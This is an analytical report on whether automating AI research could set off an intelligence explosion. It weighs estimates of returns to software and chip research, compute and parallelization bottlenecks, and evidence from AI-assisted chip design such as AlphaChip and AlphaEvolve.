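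An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower of the two sets the pace. Tadepalli expresses each as a return to research, with the usual threshold of 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher if other tasks can partly replace the ones that need people. When σ is higher, the human-only share of tasks can shrink more slowly without holding research back.

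In this analysis, an explosion can happen even though the share of tasks that need people never quite reaches zero. Forethought's analysis, by contrast, assumes that AI has taken over all research. Dropping that assumption makes the conditions easier to check, because researchers can already measure how fast AI is taking over tasks.

### What the two returns add up to

For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast software has cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Research effort is again the headcount at leading AI companies. The last column shows the efficiency returns calculated from each estimate alone.

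| What the estimate measures | Weight | Improvement per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, without hardware gains | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
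| All four combined | | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because it concerns the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The estimate is based on a small set of open models over a short period.

The fourth estimate differs from the others by a factor of ten. It comes from a study that retrained older models with and without individual innovations and found that most of the gains since 2012 appear only in large training runs. Without this estimate, the combined efficiency returns would be about 1.26. One reason to keep it is that gains that depended on ever larger training runs might not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

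Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To estimate how much research consists of tasks of each length, Tadepalli uses the human completion times of 96 METR tasks. On the resulting curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, so only 46% of it counts as software progress.

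The central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates pass the test, but the one for efficiency only just does.

Tadepalli then draws all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI becomes capable fast enough but the efficiency condition fails. Only the capability condition fails in 7%, and both fail in the remaining 7%. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the draws because time horizons have been growing almost sevenfold a year, while efficiency has grown only slightly faster than the number of researchers working on it.

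Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing which uncertain input matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth lead to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth do. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

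### Is efficiency really the bottleneck?

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. The curve of task lengths rests on only 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours. Capability returns drop to about 1.4 if the fit starts at one hour instead, and to roughly the same level if research tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Either change alone leaves them above 1, but both together lower them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

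Anthropic's own records provide a rough check on Tadepalli's central figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The share that still needed closer human involvement therefore fell from 99% to 74%, or by about a quarter. Tadepalli's figures imply a fall of about 65% over those five months. Putting Anthropic's rate into the formula, with the same allowance for larger training runs, gives capability returns of about 1 instead of 3.45.

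This comparison covers a single company for less than half a year, and the curve applies only to tasks longer than four hours. A company may also take months to hand over work that AI can already do. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that capability is safely above the threshold.

However, the efficiency estimate may be too low. Tadepalli counts any improvement in how well AI does a task as efficiency. For example, if AI became much better than the best human researchers at choosing what to work on, that would be an efficiency gain in the model. Data on the cost of reaching a fixed test score can't capture this, and forecasters who expect a fast explosion often give superhuman research judgement a central role.

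### A threshold for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They follow it through three steps: more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The loop's strength is the product of the three steps' strengths, and it must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

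They use a return to research of 1 for the first step, because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Across past models, each doubling of effective compute raised the score by about 4.5 points. Very little is known about the third step, so they calculate how strong it would have to be and find that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

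They then make a rough estimate of the actual gain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Studies from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

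Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making people four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% a point.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

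The 15% threshold assumes an r of 1. If r is instead 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the estimated 9% would be just enough.

### Why the two results can differ

An explosion happens in half of Tadepalli's simulations, while Cunningham and colleagues find the loop too weak to cause one. The two results are compatible, mostly because they cover different periods. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long-run course of progress once AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's strength earlier, while AI still adds little to the work of the human staff. During that period, even a large improvement in AI adds little to total research, so the loop is weak whatever the long-run returns are.

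A loop that is too weak today could therefore become self-sustaining later without any change in how hard ideas are to find, because human staff would do a smaller share of the work. AI might also give research a large boost over a few years, enough to pass the 15% test for a while, and then be held back by the same slow growth in efficiency that limits many of Tadepalli's simulations.

The two analyses also use different evidence. Tadepalli infers AI's usefulness in research from its performance on METR's tasks, whereas Cunningham and colleagues rely on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Test results tend to overstate practical benefits, which may explain some of the gap between the two results.

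### AI's record as a researcher in 2026

Direct measurements of AI doing AI research became much more common in 2026. Most point to rapid automation, but they are weaker evidence about a self-sustaining loop. In the clearest case, Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But engineers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if AI makes code so easy to write that they use it for less important work.

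Anthropic also compared how well people and AI decide what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 64% of the time. This comparison is more relevant than the volume of code, because research judgement is one of the skills that might keep people necessary. It doesn't measure how much faster a project would go if AI made all the decisions, since choosing the better of two next steps is easier than planning months of work.

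OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to divert scarce chips on that scale from experiments unless it expected the AI's work to be valuable. But the growth also means that research effort is now increasing much faster than headcount, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If algorithms have not sped up to match, then r, the returns to research, is lower than the historical figures suggest.

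The best AI models have mixed results on complete research tasks. They generally beat people at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they do poorly at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

This unevenness could produce a temporary spurt that looks like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as in making models run faster, and least where checking is hard, as in designing new model architectures. Some of the easy targets also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, AI can at most double the code's speed.

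The other parts of the process then limit how fast progress can go. Suppose two steps each account for half the computation used to train a model, and AI eliminates almost all of the computation in one of them. Efficiency nearly doubles, perhaps within months, and then stops improving until AI gets better at the other step. During those months, progress could meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration.

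## What could hold back the software stage?

The research equation assumes that chips are used only to run AI researchers, but AI companies also need chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. With a fixed stock of chips, better software multiplies the number of AI researchers, but it may not multiply the experiments they can run. Critics of the software explosion also doubt that millions of researchers could work at once without repeating one another's work, and that past software gains would have happened if hardware had not also grown.

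### How well can thinking replace experiments?

Suppose an AI company gains a thousand times as much research labour but no extra chips. Research speeds up enormously if careful thought can replace most experiments, but if every idea has to be tested on the same busy chips, the new researchers spend most of their time waiting.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses where research lies between these extremes. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The usual formula for total research effort, F, is:

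F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. The formula gives the two inputs equal weight, as in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At σ = 1, it becomes the square root of E × L.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
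|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are what economists call complements, and the fixed stock of chips limits the speed of research, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows once research gets close to that limit.

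This changes the condition for a software explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the usual threshold of r above 1 applies only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by labour's weight in the formula, so with equal weights for labour and compute, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

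### What spending by AI companies shows

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in researchers' wages and the rental price of chips with changes in the mix of researchers and chips each company used. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean no bottleneck.

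The other version of the model replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which are those close in size to its largest training runs. A single calculation got cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power, as buyers do when something becomes relatively more expensive and they have no good substitute for it. Here the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

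So the same spending record supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs calculations or near-frontier experiments, and the data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the fraction would not matter if the true fraction were constant. But a constant fraction also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

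The baseline estimate is only slightly more reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it falls below the threshold of 1. This might not matter for a long time, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at around 300 times today's pace.

A software explosion also fails at an intermediate σ of 1 if computing power has a large enough weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give it a weight of two thirds. Their figures for AI companies imply an r of just under 1 when labour and computing power grow together. When computing power is fixed, only labour's one-third weight counts, so the effective r falls to about 0.3.

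### Can AI researchers get by with fewer chips?

Forethought sees two main obstacles to a software explosion, the fixed stock of chips and the months it takes to train each new model, but thinks workarounds may exist. Tom Davidson argues this most fully in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks.

Davidson first disputes the numbers that sceptics use. Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, and that value caps the speed-up at five or six times. Estimates from across the economy imply caps of between 2 and 100 times. These estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress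 would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a cap of six is too low for unlimited superhuman researchers.

The positive case is that abundant AI researchers would find ways to get by with fewer chips. They could run smaller and better-designed experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make the code more efficient, or concentrate on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools around a finished model. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, and the researchers would need only one of them to go far enough.

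More efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a company halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability, it can test twice as many such models on the same chips. Sceptics can reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that the frontier moves up just as fast. Davidson answers that, if this were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips in that period, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but progress did not slow.

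That is a good reason to reject the estimate of zero, but it doesn't show that a fixed stock of chips would be enough. Research staff grew quickly over the same ten years, and larger training runs may have raised the measured gains. It also follows from Whitfill and Wu's model that switching to smaller experiments gives only a one-time gain. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand times as many. To keep that number growing, they would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of a frontier run as the frontier advances.

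Davidson estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. Across this range, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 10 to 32 times faster, and a hundred-thousandfold increase makes it 20 to 316 times faster. The bottleneck would therefore matter mostly in the later part of an explosion. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

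### A partial test at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

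Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. He or she argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone makes it only 46% faster.

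The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on that specific equation. If the exponents are right, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips needs an r above 1.8. In any case, the lack of a bottleneck at a company that keeps adding chips is weak evidence about what would happen if the company stopped adding them.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

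A second research team adds almost nothing if it writes the same paper as the first, whereas a second factory can double output by making the same goods.

The research equation allows for some of this duplication through λ. At λ = 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 4,000 times as fast. Duplication therefore reduces the benefit of extra researchers, but in the equation enough of them can still bring progress to any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, calls this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. For example, many of the calculations in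 a training run can't start until earlier ones finish.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a fixed λ of 3/4 for technology in general, but mention a variant in which researchers take on the easily divided tasks first, so each further increase in their number helps less. Trammell adds a new quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which is whatever allows researchers to split up a problem, share results and combine the pieces, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

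If Trammell's model is right, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Past growth rates would then be weak evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful and coordination is scarce, because they come from a time when researchers were usually the scarce input. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an r above 1 is still enough. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

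Hardly anyone has measured how fast these methods improve. In a small experiment described in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than one working alone. But they repeated some of one another's work, and together they cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than with human labour.

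The NanoGPT result could reflect either wasted effort or a shortage of easy discoveries. To tell which, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and observing when additional agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves.

AI researchers may well be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over the research. But copies of one model share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr working on it than with a hundred copies of Einstein. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to think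 more differently from one another than people do.

None of this limits progress that comes from making each researcher smarter. It is mainly a problem for explosions that rely on adding more researchers, but most existing models rely on that.

### Did past gains depend on bigger training runs?

By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this figure by testing individual innovations on a small model. Together, those innovations improved efficiency less than tenfold. Others from the literature added less than another factor of ten. This leaves most of the estimated gain unaccounted for, at least for small models.

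Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gains when they varied the size of the training run. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A better balance between model size and training data also became more valuable at larger scale. The researchers extrapolate that, at the scale of 2023, these two changes make up 88% of the gains they can explain, counted in orders of magnitude.

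If so, part of what analysts record as software progress comes from buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as annual gains of 2.5-fold at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Comparing these gains with the 2.4-fold annual growth in staff at leading AI companies gives an r of about 1.05 at frontier scale and 0.46 at small scale.

The frontier figures are a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also left improvements in training data out of their totals because they considered them too uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly by combining public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed and fairly small training budget, newer designs made training 3.7 times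 as efficient, and newer data made it 12 times as efficient. Small training runs have therefore become much more efficient, mostly because of improvements in data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not count.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this kind of progress inflates r, but argues that the effect is probably small because AI companies are likely to measure their gains every few months. In an invented example with a full year between models, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power of its 2025 model. The old algorithms would need 3.3 times as much computing power as the new ones to match the 2026 model. The gain is 2.5-fold if the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale instead.

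Over a full year, that difference matters. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9. More frequent measurement would shrink the correction, because training runs grow less between comparisons. Davidson made up the numbers, so the true correction could be larger or smaller. AI companies could settle this by publishing how well their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale.

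Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they had large runs to work with. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has yet observed such a shift in research at a frontier company.

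The most recent evidence suggests that AI progress depends less on ever larger training runs than it seemed to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Yet Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if better models no longer need much larger training runs but finding out how to build them still takes many experiments.

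### What is left if computing power is the limit

Suppose that research can't go faster than ten times its present pace without more chips, and that AI reaches this ceiling on its first day. Suppose also that r is 1.2, no effort is duplicated, and software efficiency doubles every 4 months at the present pace. Progress would keep accelerating without the ceiling, but the ceiling makes it slow down immediately, because ideas get harder to find and research effort can't grow to compensate. After about six months, progress is back to its present pace and software is about 16 times as efficient. That gain would have taken 16 months at the present pace, so the speed-up is useful but hardly an explosion.

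From then on, the supply of chips limits how fast software improves. When σ is below 1 and researchers are plentiful, research effort grows only as fast as computing power, and the growth rate of software efficiency settles at r times that of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, an r of 1.2 would give software gains of about 4.2-fold a year. If capacity only doubled every two years, the gains would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. Software progress could accelerate only if computing power first began to grow faster, so AI would have to design better chips or help to build many more of them.

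## What would automated chip design add?

Better chips would ease the shortage of computing power that limits software progress, and existing factories could make some of them. Chip research has also been unusually productive, with each doubling of research effort accompanied by about five doublings of computing power per dollar. But that effort included laboratories and equipment, and AI would at first supply only the thinking. Better chips also spread more slowly than better software, because a company can install new software on every chip it owns, while a new design improves only the chips made afterwards.

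### From circuit to finished chip

An AI chip is a piece of silicon with tens of billions or more transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Circuit designers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory sits beside them and how data move between the two. They describe the design in a specialised programming language. Design software turns this description into a network of simple logic circuits, places each circuit on the chip and draws the wires between them. The result is a stack of patterns, one for each layer of the chip.

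The factory then builds the layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on it, etches away the unwanted parts and repeats the cycle, for hundreds of steps in all. Process engineers look for materials, temperatures and transistor shapes that allow smaller transistors or spoil fewer chips. Lithography machines print the patterns, and only ASML makes the ones that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest layers.

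AI chips also need fast memory, which other companies make as stacks of memory chips. Packaging joins these stacks to the processor with short, dense wiring. Memory and packaging matter because a processor often sits idle waiting for data.

| Part of the work | Gains from existing factories | Gains that need new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Better layouts, simpler arithmetic, less movement of data | Designs that rely on a newer manufacturing process |
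| Manufacturing process | Better settings, fewer spoiled chips | New transistor types or materials |
| Lithography | More accurate patterns, less downtime | Machines that print finer details |
| Memory | Better control circuits | Denser memory cells, taller stacks |
| Packaging | Better arrangement of processor and memory | Finer connections between chips |

Some design gains don't show up in a chip's top speed. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an NVIDIA system that splits a workload between two groups of chips. One group handles the phase that needs the most arithmetic and the other handles the phase that needs the most memory traffic, so engineers can tune each group for its job. The chips spend less time waiting and more time on useful work, with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. Other companies, such as Groq and Cerebras, build chips around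 a different kind of memory to avoid the same delays. AI could explore many such designs without waiting for smaller transistors.

### Harder ideas, high returns

The history of Moore's Law seems to support two opposite conclusions. The 18-fold rise in research effort shows that ideas got much harder to find. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimate that diminishing returns are milder in semiconductors than in nearly all the other cases they measure, and much milder than in the economy as a whole.

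Both are true because density grew so much. At one doubling every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly three-millionfold increase. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Bloom and colleagues put β in the research equation at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy, where each doubling of effort has therefore brought only about 0.3 doublings of productivity.

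The relevant comparison for a feedback loop is between eighteen and three million, because if the researchers had been programs running on the chips, the supply of research labour would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the research.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because companies spent so much on research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra spending worthwhile.

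The estimate depends on which research is counted. Research effort grew eightfold by a narrow measure, which uses patents to identify each company's semiconductor work, and 26-fold by a broad one. Dividing the growth rate of density by the growth rate of effort gives returns of about 7 and 4.6. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, which would imply returns of 2.6, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own rise.

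Density is also only an indirect measure of computing power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Tom Davidson's 2023 estimate, based on the performance of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI. Between 2006 and 2022, each doubling of research inputs went with about 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar (range 4.3 to 7.1). It is reassuring that this is close to the density figure, but both estimates come from decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors.

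### What if only the thinking doubles?

The historical figures come from research budgets. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, but that spending also pays for equipment and materials. When effort doubles in their data, everything a laboratory uses therefore doubles, whereas doubling the number of researchers through automation would double only part of it.

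At an elasticity of substitution of 1, the correction multiplies the returns by the weight of thinking among the inputs, as it does for software. With total returns of 5, a weight of one half gives 2.5 and a weight of one third gives about 1.7. The loop stops accelerating only if the weight falls below one fifth. *GATE* makes a comparable reduction when it adjusts for human research inputs, lowering its exponent for research effort from 0.4 to 0.14. Dividing each exponent by *GATE*'s counterpart to β, about 0.077, gives returns of 5.2 before the adjustment and 1.8 after it.

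Forethought likewise expects the figure to fall once it covers thinking alone, and to fall again as chips approach physical limits, but still considers more than one doubling likely. It gives the chip-technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, if regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way, and the software loop about a 50% chance. These estimates cover each loop separately, whereas *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that speed one another up.

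Chip research therefore starts with a much larger margin above the threshold than software research. As with software, the margin can't last with a fixed set of laboratories if the elasticity is below 1. This matters less for circuit design than for manufacturing research, because engineers already test circuits in simulation before a factory makes them.

### Solomonoff's series with realistic numbers

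Solomonoff's 1985 series is the simplest form of the chip-technology loop. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

As Ord recounts, Moravec later found that machine speed doesn't have to double each time for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the steps take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and all of them together take 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the steps take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The threshold for a finite total lies just above this second case.

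The usual objection to Solomonoff is that chip research keeps getting harder. At the historical rate, that makes surprisingly little difference. Duplicated effort and a fixed supply of laboratories matter much more:

| Assumption | Second doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's original | 12 months | 4 years | 4 years |
| Research gets harder as it did under Moore's Law (β = 0.2) | 14 months | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
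| Researchers duplicate effort (GATE's λ = 0.4 and β = 0.077) | 19 months | 9 years | 10 years |
| β = 0.2, thinking has a weight of one third, and laboratories don't grow | 22 months | 14 years | 23 years |
| The same with a weight of one fifth | 24 months | 20 years | no end date |

In the last case, Moore's Law continues at its old pace, with AI replacing the growing workforce of human researchers. That would be valuable, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

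All of these timetables still share some assumptions that no chip industry could satisfy for long:

- Each new generation of chips reaches every researcher at once. In Solomonoff's series, the fifth doubling takes six weeks and the tenth less than a day and a half. Factories would have to make the new chips, and data centres install them, within that time. If no doubling can take less than six months, the first ten take seven years instead of four.
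- Faster thinking speeds up everything else in proportion, including experiments on silicon.
- Money is no constraint. Moore's Law has needed growing amounts of capital as well as labour, as Ord points out, and better researchers don't automatically pay for the next generation of equipment.
- Chips can improve forever.

The six-month minimum is only an illustration, but it removes the end date. Even with the minimum, a thousandfold improvement takes seven years, compared with twenty under Moore's Law. Solomonoff's model is therefore more useful for predicting the first few steps of the process than for predicting its end, which it does badly.

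### What AI has done in chip design

The best-known attempt to automate part of this work is Google's AlphaChip. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to arrange the large blocks on a chip, such as units of memory. The network placed the blocks one at a time. A program then scored the finished layout on estimated wire length and crowding, and the network learned from the score. It practised on earlier designs before attempting new ones. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in power use, speed and area.

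Specialists in design software disputed this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method as well as they could from what Google had published. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Igor Markov, in *The False Dawn* (2023), criticised the original comparison and the lack of data outsiders would need to repeat it.

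Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained the system on earlier designs, had used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, and had stopped training too soon. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips.

The attempted replication's lack of practice on earlier chips is a serious flaw, since learning from them was the main idea. But use in production proves that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, not that the best conventional tools would have done worse. Outsiders can't run the comparison that would settle the matter because Google's chip designs are secret. Either way, the answer matters little for an intelligence explosion. By Google's own figures, AlphaChip shortened the wires in the blocks it laid out by about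 3 to 6% compared with layouts by Google's engineers. Arranging blocks is only one step in designing a chip, and a better arrangement doesn't multiply computing power.

Later systems handled other design steps. NVIDIA reported in 2022 that a learning system called PrefixRL had designed an adding circuit that was just as fast as a commercial tool's version and a quarter smaller, and that the company's Hopper chips contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. In *ChipNeMo* (2023), Liu, Ene and colleagues at NVIDIA trained language models further on the company's internal documents and code. The models answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for design tools and summarised bug reports.

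Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this loop, because it used language models to improve the hardware that such models run on. The models propose changes to a program, and the system keeps those that pass automatic tests. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming AI chip. The saving was modest, and ordinary design software found the same redundancy at a later step.

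Lithography is an example outside circuit design. Before printing a layer, engineers calculate a distorted pattern that will come out right on the wafer. NVIDIA moved this calculation to graphics processors, and reported in 2024 that 350 of its systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones and that generative AI could further double the speed. TSMC was then putting the software into production. Faster calculation lets engineers correct patterns more accurately for the printing machines they already have, though most of the speedup came from better use of hardware rather than AI.

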